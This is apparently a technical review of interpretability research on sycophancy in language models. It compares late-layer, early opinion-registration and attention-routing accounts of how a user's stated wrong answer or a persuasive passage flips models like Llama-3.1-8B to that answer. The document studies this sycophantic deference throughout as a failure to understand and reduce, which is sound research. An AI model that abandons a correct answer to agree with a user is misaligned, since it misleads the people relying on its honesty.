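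A single process could produce the same delay, because the KL divergence depends on the overall scale of the lens scores and the Decision Score does not. Suppose that at some layer of the plain run, the correct letter scores 0.4, the user's letter 0.2 and the other two 0. In the opinion run, the first two scores are swapped. The Decision Scores have then swapped completely, but the KL divergence over the four letters is only 0.01. If later layers multiply all these scores by 20, the Decision Scores stay the same and the divergence rises to 3.9. Wang and colleagues note that the lens tends to give flatter, more generic distributions in early layers. The divergence would therefore rise late even if the later layers only amplified an existing preference.

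It is also unclear where the divergence peaks. Wang and colleagues write that it peaks "around layer 23" in Llama, but they choose layer 32 for their patches because they say the divergence peaks there. They also describe it as negligible until about layer 24 for opinions that come with a claim of expertise. Perhaps the divergence starts to rise steeply near layer 23 and peaks at layer 32, but the conference version still gives both layers as the peak.

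A logit lens peak at the last layer would be a poor guide to where the user's opinion affects the answer. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) compared lens readings with the effects of interventions in 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 models, on tasks unrelated to sycophancy. The logit lens readings rose until the last layer, but interventions had their largest effect at an earlier one.

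### The patches at layer 32

Wang and colleagues applied a restoring patch and an inducing patch at their chosen layer. They report that Llama's sycophancy "dropped 36%" with the restoring patch and "increased to 47%" with the inducing patch. They take these results as confirmation that late-layer representations cause sycophancy.

Llama-3.1-8B has only 32 layers. If layer 32 means the output of the final one, each patched run must give exactly the answers of the run that supplied the vector, as with any patch at the last layer:

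$$\text{agreement after restoring} = p_{\text{plain}}, \qquad \text{agreement after inducing} = p_{\text{opinion}}$$

Here $p_{\text{opinion}}$ is how often the model gives the user's answer in the opinion run, and $p_{\text{plain}}$ is how often it chooses the same wrong option in the plain run.

The published rates match this prediction, since a complete exchange of answers would give an induced rate of about 47%. Wang and colleagues plot Llama's rate for a bare opinion but don't tabulate it. The lowest rate for a bare opinion among their seven models was 46.6%, and Llama's rates with a description of expertise were 45.8% to 48.7%.

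The restoring result also matches if "36%" means percentage points. Agreement would then fall from about 47% to 11%. The user's option was chosen at random from the three wrong ones, so a plain-run rate of 11% implies that the model gets about 33% of questions wrong and 67% right, which is plausible for this model. If "36%" meant a relative fall, agreement would end at about 30%, which a complete exchange could produce only if the plain run's accuracy were around 10%, well below guessing. Percentage points are therefore more likely, and on that reading both patches had the same effect that a final-layer swap would have under any mechanism.

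The patches in Qwen add little evidence because they were at layer 27 of 28, which left at most one layer to process the patched vector. A patch at layer 19 of Llama would have been a real test, because 13 layers would still have had to turn the patched vector into an answer.

### The crossover in medical questions

Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, intervened at an earlier point. They used questions from the US medical licensing exam and added a wrong hint after the answer options, such as "A person who is Board-Certified Physician thinks the answer is B." Because the opinion is a third person's and not the user's, the behavior is closely related to sycophantic agreement but not identical to it. On questions the models had answered correctly without the hint, the physician's hint reduced accuracy to 15% in Llama-3.1-8B,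 29% in Qwen3-8B and 34% in Gemma-2-9B.

The crossover is the first layer from which the lens probability of the hinted letter stays at least 0.05 above that of the correct letter. In Gemma, the hinted run closely followed the plain run up to this layer, where the correct letter's probability fell sharply and the hinted letter's rose sharply. The table compares these crossovers with the points where other studies found the lens curves separating. The studies use different criteria and number layers differently, so small differences between the layers mean little.

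| Study | Model | Layers | Turning point or crossover | Approximate depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 19 | 59% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 22 | 79% |
| Joswin and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 17 | 53% |
| Joswin and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 28 | 67% |
| Joswin and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 36 | 29 | 81% |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 16 | 50% |

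"Late" thus covers anything from the middle of the network to four-fifths of the way through. In the three Llama results, the answer becomes readable at nearly the same depth, even though the position of the opinion differs. Wang and colleagues put the opinion before the question, while Joswin and colleagues put it after the options, so that it cannot act indirectly through the question and option tokens.

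The depth at which the two runs split probably has little to do with the opinion. Chen and colleagues found that in Llama the correct answer in the plain run and the user's answer in the opinion run both start to rise after layer 16. Before that, the lens gives each of the four letters about the same probability. The runs can't differ in which letter they favour until the model starts to favour one, so the lens would show a late split however early the opinion began to affect the model.

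### Adding the difference back in

Joswin and colleagues also tested whether the last token's vector at the crossover layer can cause the wrong answer. For each question *q*, they subtracted the vector in the plain run from the vector in the run with the physician's hint, then added the difference to the plain run:

$$v_q = h_q^{\text{hint}} - h_q^{\text{plain}}, \qquad h_q^{\text{plain}} + v_q = h_q^{\text{hint}}$$

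The second equation shows that this amounts to an inducing patch. On questions that the hint had flipped, it switched 63% to 82% of answers to the hinted letter, depending on the model. A swap at layer 32 would have made this result inevitable, but here about 14 layers still had to run in Llama, on a prompt without the hint. Most of the hint's effect must therefore have reached the last token by the crossover. In the remaining 18% to 37% of cases, the later layers may have rebuilt the correct answer from the question, or part of the hint's effect may normally arrive after that point.

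Joswin and colleagues then added the average of these vectors to every question. The average vector flipped at most 7% of answers, no better than a random vector did. They conclude that the signal is tied to the content of each question, that there is no general "trust more" direction, and that simple vector-based fixes won't work.

The failure of the average is weaker evidence than it seems. As a simplification, suppose that each difference vector has a part *g* that is the same for every question, a part that promotes the stated letter and a part that demotes the correct one:

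$$v_q \approx g + u_{\text{stated}(q)} - u_{\text{correct}(q)}$$

Across many questions, each letter is sometimes the stated answer and sometimes the correct one, so the letter parts largely cancel and the average is close to *g*. But the plain prompt contains no hint, so even if *g* were a perfect "agree with the suggestion" signal, the model would have no reason to choose the hinted letter. A better test would average only over questions that share both the same stated letter and the same correct letter. If that average flipped answers as often as the individual vectors do, the vectors' question-specific content would be little more than a pair of letters.

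A second experiment comes closer to testing a general direction. Joswin and colleagues took the difference between runs with a physician's hint and runs with the same hint from a first-year medical student, and added it to the student runs, where the hint is present. Adding each question's own difference lowered accuracy towards the level in the physician runs, but adding the average difference again had a negligible effect. This is evidence against a general direction at the crossover layer. It is weaker evidence against one at earlier layers, where a signal to give the hint more weight could still influence the heads that retrieve the answer.

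Kumarappan and Mujoo had partial success with an average direction in Llama-3.1-8B, using prompts in which three other models argued for a wrong answer. At layer 25, they subtracted four times the mean difference between runs with and without these arguments. The probability of the promoted answer fell by 32.5 percentage points, but the probability of the correct answer rose by only 10.5, and the rest went to the other two wrong options. The prompts and interventions differ from those of Joswin and colleagues, which makes direct comparison difficult. Still, the result suggests that a shared direction can make a suggested answer less likely without containing the information needed to restore the correct one.

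### Before the answer becomes readable

Evidence strongly supports the late-layer view on when the answer becomes readable. Three groups using different prompts found that in Llama-3.1-8B the wrong answer starts to lead at the last token at around layers 16 to 19. These results don't show when the opinion reaches the last token. The lens curves would look the same whether late heads attend to the opinion sentence and replace the answer, or retrieve an answer as usual from a last token that the opinion has already altered.

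Kumarappan and Mujoo's restoring patches suggest that the override starts earlier, at least for arguments from other models. The lens first showed the wrong answer ahead at layer 17. Patches at layers 10 to 12 had no effect, but a patch at layer 14 restored 38% of the lost probability of the correct answer, and one at layer 16 restored 87%. Much of the damage was therefore present at the last token before layer 17. Kumarappan and Mujoo contrast this mid-layer effect with the late-layer shift that Wang and colleagues found for a single user's opinion. But the lens results for the two kinds of pressure are only a layer or two apart, and a patch at the final layer cannot show that a user's opinion acts later.

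## The view that the opinion is registered early and biases answer retrieval

In a paper from September 2026, Chen and colleagues argue that the late layers of a sycophantic model function normally but receive biased input. Several layers earlier, a few attention heads write the user's opinion into the last token's residual stream, in a form that the logit lens cannot read. Chen and colleagues call this step opinion registration. During answer retrieval, which comes later, the model writes an answer at the last token in a form that the output layer can read. The registered opinion biases retrieval towards the user's option.

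A patch that restores the correct answer cannot separate the two steps on its own, because it may remove the opinion or supply the correct answer letter directly. Separating them requires another comparison, in which the model changes its answer letter for a reason unrelated to an opinion.

### The questions and the label-swapped run

The questions come from 15 MMLU subjects in the natural sciences, medicine and engineering. Chen and colleagues left out subjects such as mathematics and formal logic, because multi-step computation probably relies on different mechanisms from factual recall. They also dropped questions with prompts of more than 1,000 characters. The remaining 2,476 went through four screens for each of three models: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Gemma-2-9B-it. A question stayed in a model's sample only if it met all of these conditions:

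1. The model prefers the correct letter in the plain run.
2. When the correct option and a wrong option exchange letters but keep their places, the model prefers the letter now attached to the correct text. This has to hold for each of the three wrong options.
3. When the two options exchange texts but the letters stay in place, the model again prefers the letter next to the correct text, for each of the three wrong options.
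4. At least one wrong option scores higher than the correct answer once the user endorses it.

The two swapping conditions remove questions on which the model repeats a memorized letter without tracking the options. If several wrong opinions flip the answer, the opinion run uses the one with the strongest effect. The sample therefore contains only questions that the model answers robustly but gets wrong under at least one opinion, and the results may not hold for other questions.

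Swapping the letters also provides the control. In the helium question, helium is option (D) and hydrogen is option (B). The label-swapped run contains no opinion and keeps both texts in place, but labels helium (B) and hydrogen (D).

| Run | Letter of helium | User's opinion | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | D | None | D, helium |
| Opinion | D | B | B, hydrogen |
| Label-swapped | B | None | B, helium |

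The model's answer letter changes from D to B in both the opinion run and the label-swapped run, but in the label-swapped run B is correct. If a patch from the plain run restores D in both, it acts on the mechanism that produces the letter, whereas if it restores D only in the opinion run, it acts on something the opinion added.

### Where recovery begins

Chen and colleagues copied the last token's residual stream from the plain run into the label-swapped run and the opinion run, one layer at a time. In Llama, recovery in the label-swapped run stayed near zero up to layer 16 and jumped at layer 17. In the opinion run, it began to rise around layer 12. For about five layers, this copying therefore undid part of the opinion's effect but barely changed the letter the model gave after the labels were swapped.

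The start of retrieval is well determined. The critical layer is the last one at which median recovery in the label-swapped run stays below 0.1. This is layer 16 in Llama, layer 17 in Mistral and layer 27 in Gemma, and any threshold between 0.050 and 0.131 gives the same three layers. Median recovery exceeds 0.66 within the next two layers in every model. Logit lens results are consistent with this, since the correct letter's share of the probability among the four letters is still near a quarter at the critical layer and first exceeds 0.4 one layer later. The crossovers that Joswin and colleagues found in Llama and Gemma also come one layer after the critical layer.

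The layer at which registration starts is less certain. "Around layer 12" describes where a curve begins to rise and is not based on a threshold. Some of the opinion may arrive earlier and go undetected if later heads deliver it again after a patch. Kumarappan and Mujoo's patches against other models' arguments began to work in Llama between layers 12 and 14, which is consistent with this timing.

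### Why the logit lens misses the earlier step

The lens compares the last token's vector with the output directions of the four letters. Suppose an opinion head adds a vector *r* to that token. Leaving aside the rescaling step, the lens reading of B's lead over D changes by

$$(w_B - w_D)^\top r$$

where $w_B$ and $w_D$ are the rows of the unembedding matrix for the two letters. If *r* is at right angles to the difference between those rows, the reading does not change at all, however large *r* is.

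A later attention head compares the last token with earlier positions through a different matrix, $W_{QK}$. Adding *r* raises or lowers the head's raw attention score for position *s* by

$$r^\top W_{QK}\, x_s$$

This effect can be large even when the lens reading is zero. The vector may direct a retrieval head to the tokens of option (B), in which case B becomes readable with the lens only after that head has copied it to the last token.

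For ordinary answers too, the layer that determines the answer comes before the layer where the lens can read it. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) patched between versions of the same question that had the correct option in different positions. In Olmo 7B Instruct, an open model with 32 layers, layer 24 determined which letter the model would give, but the lens scores rose most at layers 26 and 29. A patch that works before the lens shows anything therefore doesn't prove that there is a separate step for opinions. The label-swapped run is a better comparison because both of its curves come from patching.

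### Choosing an option and choosing a letter

The control has its own gap, because a model may choose an option before it chooses a letter. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B as the models answered school science questions. At the line break after the last option, a probe could identify the option the model would choose. When they shuffled the letters but left the option texts in place, the probe still identified the chosen option's position in the list, but not its new letter. The letter became decodable only in later layers, close to the point where the model answers. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, provides causal evidence of a similar sequence in Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2, which compute the answer's position and then look up the letter at that position.

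Helium is the fourth option in both the plain run and the label-swapped run. If the last token already held a marker for "fourth option" at layer 14, copying it into the label-swapped run would change nothing, because the fourth option is correct there too. In the opinion run, the same marker might restore the correct answer by competing with the opinion still present there. The flat part of the label-swap curve therefore rules out that the last token holds the answer's letter early, but it could still hold the answer's position in the list.

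Evidence from other models is divided on whether the last token holds such a marker. In Olmo, Wiegreffe and colleagues found that the decisive layer was 24 when the two prompts differed in the correct option's position, but 29 when they differed only in their labels (letters in one prompt, numbers in the other). They suggest that layer 24 encodes the position and layer 29 the symbol at that position. This five-layer gap is as long as the one between registration and retrieval in Llama. Wong and colleagues, however, could decode little about the winner from the tokens just before the answer until the later layers.

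Patching from a run with the answer texts exchanged would be a direct test, because it changes the position of the correct answer and keeps the letters fixed. Chen and colleagues use exchanged texts only to screen questions, but their results for single heads provide some of the missing evidence.

### Opinion heads and answer retrieval heads

Patching each attention head's output at the last token revealed two groups of heads. In the label-swapped run, the heads with strong effects were almost all in layer 17 or later. In the opinion run, heads in these late layers again had strong effects, as did a set of heads several layers before the critical layer. Chen and colleagues call the early group opinion heads and the late group answer retrieval heads, and study the ten strongest of each in Llama.

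Late heads' effect sizes in the label-swapped run correlate strongly with their effect sizes in the opinion run (0.85), so largely the same heads produce the new letter after a relabelling and the user's letter after an opinion. For early heads the correlation is only 0.26, partly because of how the boundary was drawn. The critical layer marks the end of the band in which patches barely affect the label-swapped run, so early heads' effects in that run vary little, which limits the correlation. The large effects of some early heads in the opinion run are stronger evidence that they form a separate group.

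Chen and colleagues used probes to test what information each group of heads carries. They reduced each head's output at the last token to ten principal components, the directions in which the outputs vary most, then trained separate probes for the correct answer and the user's answer. In the opinion run, the outputs of opinion heads strongly encode the user's answer but carry little information about the correct one. In the plain run, they encode neither. Retrieval heads strongly encode the correct answer in the plain run and the user's answer in the opinion run, so their output follows whichever answer the model is about to give.

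A probe for the letter would also detect an early marker for the position, because the letters are in their normal order in both the plain run and the opinion run, so (D) is always the fourth option. The opinion heads' outputs in the plain run contain little information about the correct answer in either form, so copying them into the opinion run can hardly restore the answer by supplying it. The patch must work mainly by removing the opinion. The probes could still have missed a weak signal for the correct answer, because the ten components leave out directions in which the outputs vary only slightly.

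### Patching and ablating the opinion heads

Chen and colleagues measured the combined effect of the opinion heads by patching them cumulatively, starting with the head that had the largest individual effect. The screens had kept only cases in which the model's answer matched the user's, so the rate of sycophantic agreement was 100% before patching. In Llama, patching four heads lowered the rate to 13.5%, and patching more made little difference. The opinion is spread over more heads in Mistral and Gemma.

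They also ablated heads one at a time. The table shows the changes in accuracy in percentage points. Before ablation, accuracy on these samples is 0% in the opinion run and 100% in the plain run, so plain accuracy can only fall.

| Model | Agreement after cumulative patching | Largest gain in accuracy under the opinion from ablating one head | Largest loss of plain accuracy from ablating one head |
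|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% (4 heads) | 44 | 6 |
| Mistral-7B | 18.6% (10 heads) | 16.0 | 4.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23.0% (10 heads), 13.1% (20 heads) | 17.8 | 5.3 |

Different heads may produce the largest gain and the largest loss. A switch to a third, equally wrong option improves the agreement rate but not the accuracy figures. In Llama, ablating a small set of opinion heads together removed most of the sycophantic agreement with little loss of plain accuracy.

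The order of the heads in cumulative ablation differs from the order in cumulative patching. For patching, the heads follow the size of their individual patching effects, which measure how much of the opinion's effect each one carries. For ablation, Chen and colleagues first removed each head alone and scored it by

$$\text{score} = \text{accuracy in the plain run} + \text{accuracy in the opinion run}$$

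One head may serve several functions, and the size of its patching effect does not show what else ablating it would remove. Suppose that removing head X raises accuracy under the opinion to 40% but lowers plain accuracy to 70%, while removing head Y yields 20% and 99%. Head X may well carry more of the opinion, but Y is ablated first because its two accuracies sum to 119, compared with 110 for X. The ablation order therefore ranks heads by their usefulness as intervention targets, not by how much of the opinion they carry.

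### Other ways of stating an opinion

Chen and colleagues repeated the head-by-head patching with three other kinds of prompt to test whether the early heads carry the user's opinion in general or respond only to the letter in "I believe the answer is (B)". They compared the heads' effects with those in the original format. A head that carries the opinion should have an effect however the user words it, but one that responds only to the letter should lose its effect when the letter is removed.

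The first comparison used TriviaQA, whose questions the model answers in its own words. TriviaQA has no list of wrong options, so each wrong answer came from the model's runner-up guesses. Claude Haiku 4.5 then checked that the guess was a sensible answer and not another name for the correct one. The logit difference compares the first tokens of the correct and wrong answers, so those tokens had to differ. The early heads' effects correlated at 0.85 with those on MMLU, even though the TriviaQA prompts contain no answer letters.

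In the two-turn conversation, the user names another answer after the model answers correctly. This format's correlation with the single-turn format was 0.73, the lowest of the three. A lower correlation is unsurprising because the second turn adds the model's earlier answer and the user's rejection of it, along with the new opinion.

The third format replaced the letter with a description that shared no content word with the option. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 7,428 of these descriptions, with a median length of ten words. The correlation was 0.86. To follow such an opinion, the model has to work out which option the description fits, so the heads cannot depend on a shared content word.

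In each of the three formats, eight of the ten strongest early heads were also among the ten strongest in the original format. Llama has 544 heads up to the critical layer, so two unrelated lists of ten would share about 0.2 heads on average. The observed overlap is easier to interpret than the correlations, because a few strong heads among hundreds of weak ones can inflate a correlation. Chen and colleagues report the same pattern in Mistral and Gemma. The pattern does not extend to pushback such as "Are you sure?", which names no answer and engages a largely different set of heads.

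### Whether the heads copy tokens

Induction heads offer a simpler explanation for some of these results. When a token recurs, an induction head attends to the token that followed it earlier and promotes that token as the next one. The opinion in the original prompt contains "the answer is (B", and the prompt ends with "the answer is (", so an induction head would promote "B".

Chen and colleagues tested for this with strings of 50 random tokens, each repeated once. The attention score measures how much a head attends to the token that followed the current token's first occurrence. The copying score measures how strongly the head's output promotes the correct next token, compared with 512 random tokens. They classified a head as an induction head if it was in the top 5% on both scores. Seven heads in Llama qualified, but none was an opinion head, and all ten opinion heads had copying scores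 of about zero. Five of the 20 opinion heads in Mistral and three of the 20 in Gemma were in the top 5% for attention, but none was in the top 5% for copying.

However, the induction check uses random tokens, which have no meaning, and some heads copy meaning. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) describe concept-level induction heads, which copy whole words or phrases instead of single tokens and also help with tasks such as translating a word. When they ablated the token-level heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied verbatim. A concept-level head could score low on random tokens and still convey "hydrogen" when the user had only described it. The induction check and the descriptions together make literal copying an unlikely explanation, but the opinion heads could still be copying the meaning of the user's answer.

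### A reference or the answer itself

An opinion head might write a reference to the user's answer, such as "the second option" or "the answer in the opinion sentence", which later layers use to find the answer in the prompt. Or it might write the answer itself, encoded so that later layers only need to convert it into words. Chen and colleagues call these the reference account and the content account. The logit lens could miss either kind of signal.

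*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes how models use references to track characters' beliefs in stories. The model creates a reference at an early token and copies it to two places. One copy, the address, sits next to the information the model will need, and the other, the pointer, goes to a later token. An attention head at the later token finds the position where the address matches the pointer and copies the information stored there. In sycophantic agreement, the opinion head would write the pointer at the last token, and a retrieval head would use it to find option (B) and copy its letter.

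To decide between the accounts, Chen and colleagues transplanted head outputs between unrelated TriviaQA questions. Suppose that one prompt asks for the capital of Australia and the user says Sydney, while another asks who wrote *Emma* and the user says Charlotte Brontë. They would copy a head's output at the last token from the Australia prompt into the *Emma* prompt and measure how much more probable "Sydney" becomes:

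$$\log p_{\text{patched}}(\text{Sydney}) - \log p_{\text{unpatched}}(\text{Sydney})$$

If the head carries the answer itself, Sydney should become more probable even in a question about novels, but not if the head carries a reference, because the new prompt contains nothing for it to refer to. Retrieval heads substantially raised the probability of the transplanted answer, and opinion heads had about a fifth of their effect. Opinion heads also had much smaller effects than retrieval heads in Mistral and Gemma.

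The result is good evidence against one form of the content account, in which the heads hold an answer that later layers can output in any prompt. It is much weaker evidence that the heads carry references. Retrieval heads write in a form that the output layer reads directly, so they would do well in this test whatever the opinion heads carry. The comparison also doesn't adjust for how large an effect each group has within its own question. On MMLU, the ten strongest heads in each group had almost the same average effect, 0.116 for early heads and 0.118 for late ones, which suggests that the opinion heads aren't just weaker. But those figures come from a different task, and the late heads' figure comes from label swaps.

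Some signals also fit neither account neatly. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes a pointer that starts at an entity, travels to the last token and leads back to that entity. If opinion heads wrote "Sydney" as a search term for later heads to match against the prompt, the signal would contain the answer but still fail in a prompt that never mentions Sydney. The heads may also carry a mixture of signals, since a fifth of the effect remains and a pure reference should leave almost none.

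Another weakness of the trivia test is that the reference account predicts only a very small effect, which would also occur if the transplanted vector had become meaningless for any other reason. A multiple-choice version could test a positive prediction. One could copy an opinion head's output from a question where the user endorsed the second option into a question where the user endorsed the third. If the output refers to a position, it should make the second option of the new question more likely, whatever its text. *MIB* uses this logic for ordinary answers, with pairs of prompts that differ in both the answer's position and its letter. On school science questions, transferring the part of the vector that encodes position produced the predicted letter in up to 84% of cases in Llama-3.1 and 88% in Gemma-2. Models can therefore use references to list positions when they answer. This does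 not establish whether opinion heads write such references, and the trivia questions cannot test that because they have no list.

The failure of the average hint vector in Joswin and colleagues' experiments also does not help to choose between these explanations. They took their vectors at the crossover layer, where retrieval has already begun. Averaging over questions would also cancel references to different options, just as it cancels different answers. On balance, the evidence favours a signal that depends on its own prompt over an answer that works in any prompt, but it does not establish what the signal refers to.

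### What becomes of the late-layer findings

The measurements of Wang and colleagues still hold under this account, but their interpretation changes. The Decision Scores of the two runs separate when they do because the model only then begins to retrieve any answer. The model never comes to favour the correct answer when the prompt contains an opinion, which fits poorly with an override but is expected if retrieval is biased from the start.

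The late heads also look less like a mechanism specific to sycophancy. They function mostly the same way whether the letter changes because of an opinion or because of a new label. The most influential head that Sun and colleagues found, head 24 in layer 17 of a Llama-3 model, is in the first layer after the critical one and copies whichever option it attends to, as expected of a retrieval head. Nine of the ten strongest retrieval heads are already present in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, before any training as an assistant.

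This view suggests intervening on the opinion heads rather than the retrieval heads. Late-layer patches can restore the correct answer because they replace what the retrieval heads have written, but switching those heads off should also make the model worse at answering ordinary questions. Removing the opinion heads should leave retrieval in place and reduce much of its bias, which is consistent with the small losses of plain accuracy in all three models.

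The connection between the opinion heads and the retrieval heads is still partly inferred. Chen and colleagues show that the opinion heads come first, that their outputs indicate the user's answer, and that the retrieval heads later write that answer. They do not use path patching to test whether the opinion heads act through the retrieval heads, so MLP layers or other heads could help convert the opinion into an answer. Their head patches also cover only the last token, so they would miss any heads that carry the opinion to the tokens of option (B).

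## The view that persuasion redirects attention between the answer options

In a paper first posted in May 2026 and later revised, Sun and colleagues argue that the decisive change occurs at the tokens of the answer options. In their account, a persuasive text makes one option's tokens draw more attention from a few mid-layer attention heads, which then copy that option to the last token.

### A persuasive passage instead of a bare opinion

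The experiments use NQ2, a set of 489 four-choice factual questions. Each has nine short passages that argue for a wrong answer by appealing to logic, credibility or emotion. In the revised version, the user asks the question, offers to "make the case for the answer I believe", and then gives the passage followed by the options. In the plain run, the user says they have no preferred answer. Llama-3-8B answered 62% of the questions correctly in that run, and the passages led it to a wrong answer in 47% of those cases.

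When a passage states the user's belief and gives reasons for it, a model may change its answer because the user holds the belief or because of the reasons given. The first version of the paper labelled the passage "additional context" and did not attribute it to the user, yet the same attention head had the largest effect. The mechanism therefore doesn't seem to need a user's endorsement. It may also explain the response to "I believe the answer is (B)", but that is an inference.

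The passage also comes before the options, so the option tokens can take up information from it.

### Decision heads

Sun and colleagues rank components by a restoration score. It is the average gain in the correct answer's probability from a restoring patch on one component *c* at the last token:

$$R(c) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,p_{\text{correct}}(\text{passage},\ c \leftarrow c_{\text{plain}}) - p_{\text{correct}}(\text{passage})\,\big]$$

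Sun and colleagues patch only cases where the passage switched the model to the promoted answer and the chosen answer led by at least 10 percentage points in both runs. For Llama-3, that leaves 277 passages on 64 questions.

Head 24 in layer 17 scored 47.28 points, and the next-highest head scored 12.00. Sun and colleagues call these dominant heads "decision heads" and found one each in Llama-3-8B, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-7B, and two in Qwen3-4B. MLP layers had little effect. Patching Qwen's two decision heads separately restored 28 and 36 points, but patching them together restored 80. Evidently, each head can partly maintain the wrong answer when only the other is patched.

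These heads also respond to good evidence. On BBQ, a benchmark of ambiguous questions that become answerable with extra context, head 24 was again the most influential of Llama-3's 1,024 heads. This head therefore seems to be part of how the model chooses between options in general, and persuasion seems to work through it.

### Four options as four corners

Sun and colleagues recorded the output of head 24 at the last token. The three directions in which it varies most account for 84.5% of the variation, and a fourth adds only 1.9%. In these three dimensions, the outputs form four clusters, one for each option, near the corners of a triangular pyramid. The output jumps from the correct option's corner to the promoted option's corner when a passage succeeds, and stays where it was when the passage fails.

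The directions that form the pyramid account for the effect. Restoring only the part of the output that lies in them raised the correct answer's probability by 50.41 percentage points, while restoring everything else lowered it by 0.36. This result matters more than the pyramid shape, which is unsurprising because any four equally spaced points form one.

Sun and colleagues conclude that persuasion causes a discrete switch rather than gradually eroding the model's confidence. They drop prompts on which two answers were nearly tied, which probably makes the switch look cleaner than it is. A head that gives nearly all its attention to one option would also show an abrupt switch even if the scores that determine its attention changed gradually.

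The last token's vector shows little grouping by option just before head 24 acts. The vector could already encode the user's opinion in directions that the plot does not show, because Sun and colleagues chose the three plotted directions to fit the head's output.

### Evidence that the heads copy

A decision head might compute an answer from the evidence, or it might copy whichever option it attends to. Sun and colleagues first tested what the head writes by passing the average vector of each option's tokens through the head's $W_{OV}$ matrix. In the first version of the paper, each result pointed in nearly the same direction as the head's actual output for that option, with cosine similarities of at least 0.94, while the similarities with other options were all negative. The option tokens thus already encode their own identity, and the head copies that information into its output.

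If the head copies the option it attends to, persuasion must work mainly by shifting its attention to a different option. Sun and colleagues tested this in all four models by patching only the attention weights over the list of options. The table shows how many percentage points this patch added to the correct answer's probability, compared with replacing the head's whole output.

| Model and head | Whole output | Attention only | Ratio |
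|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, layer 17 head 24 | 47.28 | 42.10 | 89% |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 29 head 11 | 65.72 | 56.87 | 87% |
| OLMo-2-7B, layer 18 head 19 | 36.42 | 27.05 | 74% |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 24 head 31 | 36.10 | 28.16 | 78% |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 24 head 29 | 28.36 | 19.93 | 70% |

This is strong evidence that redirected attention accounts for most of what these heads contribute. Sun and colleagues go further and write that the heads are "not reasoning over evidence". That may be true of the heads themselves, but earlier layers could still have weighed the evidence and shaped the attention scores accordingly.

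The heads attend mostly to the line break that ends each option, and much less to the option's letter. *Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) had already identified heads that select and copy an option, and found that the most informative tokens were the line break and the full stop before it. These tokens come after the option's text, so their representations can include information from all of it.

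Wong and colleagues provide independent evidence that these positions carry a judgement of each option, even without persuasion. They trained a probe on the line breaks in school science questions to detect whether the model would choose the preceding option. On a different task, in which the prompt states an object's colour and then asks for it, the same probe ranked the right option first every time from the middle layers onwards. The line break after (B) cannot encode how (B) compares with (C) and (D), because the model has not yet read them. It can hold a score for (B), and a later head can compare the scores.

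### The routing feature

In the notation used earlier, the raw attention score from the last token *T* to token *s* is $x_T^\top W_{QK}\, x_s$. The last token supplies the query, which determines what the head looks for, and the score measures how well the key from token *s* matches that query.

Sun and colleagues approximate this score using a single direction on each side, $u_q$ for the query and $u_k$ for the key:

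$$x_T^\top W_{QK}\, x_s \;\approx\; \underbrace{(x_T^\top u_q)}_{\text{last token}}\ \underbrace{(u_q^\top W_{QK}\, u_k)}_{\text{fixed weights}}\ \underbrace{(u_k^\top x_s)}_{\text{token } s}$$

They choose the two directions that best reproduce the head's raw scores over many prompts. This is called a rank-one approximation because it replaces the whole matrix with the product of two vectors. The first two factors are the same for every option in a given prompt. If *c* is their product, the softmax gives the ratio of the attention on a token of option (B) to that on a token of option (D) as

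$$\frac{a_{T,B}}{a_{T,D}} = \exp\!\big(c\,(u_k^\top x_B - u_k^\top x_D)\big)$$

As long as *c* is positive, the token with the highest key-side value $u_k^\top x_s$ receives the most attention. Sun and colleagues call this value the option-routing feature. Suppose it is 2.0 for (B) and 1.5 for (D). With *c* = 1, (B) gets 1.6 times as much attention as (D), and with *c* = 4 it gets 7.4 times as much. The last token affects how much more attention the top option gets, but not which option that is.

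The derivation leaves out the rotary encoding, which these models use to represent token positions, but removing that encoding left the most-attended option unchanged in at least 94% of prompts. The derivation also requires the last token's factor to be positive. Sun and colleagues imposed this condition when fitting the directions, and it held on every test prompt without being imposed.

To test whether the feature controls the choice, they removed it from all of a decision head's keys and then added a large amount of it at the line break of one option. They targeted each of the four options in turn, so if the intervention had no effect, the model would choose the targeted option 25% of the time. Llama-3 chose it 56% of the time, and Qwen3 chose it 90% of the time with both of its decision heads changed. Random directions of the same kind had almost no effect.

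The feature can therefore steer the answer, but the last token may still help choose the option. The approximation reduces the last token to one number that applies equally to all options, so it cannot represent a query such as "look for the second option". If persuasion produced such queries, the approximation should rank the options badly. The published checks of its accuracy cover every token in the prompt, so a good overall fit could hide errors among the four options.

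### From the passage to the options

Sun and colleagues used anonymized versions of the passages as controls to find what changes the routing feature. For a passage about Christopher Columbus, the control begins "A person was a skilled navigator". They kept only controls on which the model still answered correctly, then patched attention outputs at the option tokens. In the first version of the paper, the strongest effect in Llama-3 came from layers 8 to 12. In the revision, the layers with the strongest effects on the routing feature and those with the strongest effects on the answer were generally several layers before the decision heads.

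In the revision, Sun and colleagues also looked for individual heads that draw on the passage when processing the options and that change the answer when patched at the options. They then patched eight such heads together in each model. The table shows what share of the probability gap between the original and control passages each patch closed.

| Model | Inducing patch | Restoring patch |
|---|---|---|
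| Llama-3-8B | 72% | 46% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12% | 63% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 66% | 55% |
| Qwen3-4B | 32% | 26% |

In Llama-3 and OLMo-2, these heads carry a large part of the effect through the option tokens. In Qwen3, most of the effect must depend on something else, and in Gemma-3, the result depends heavily on the direction of the patch.

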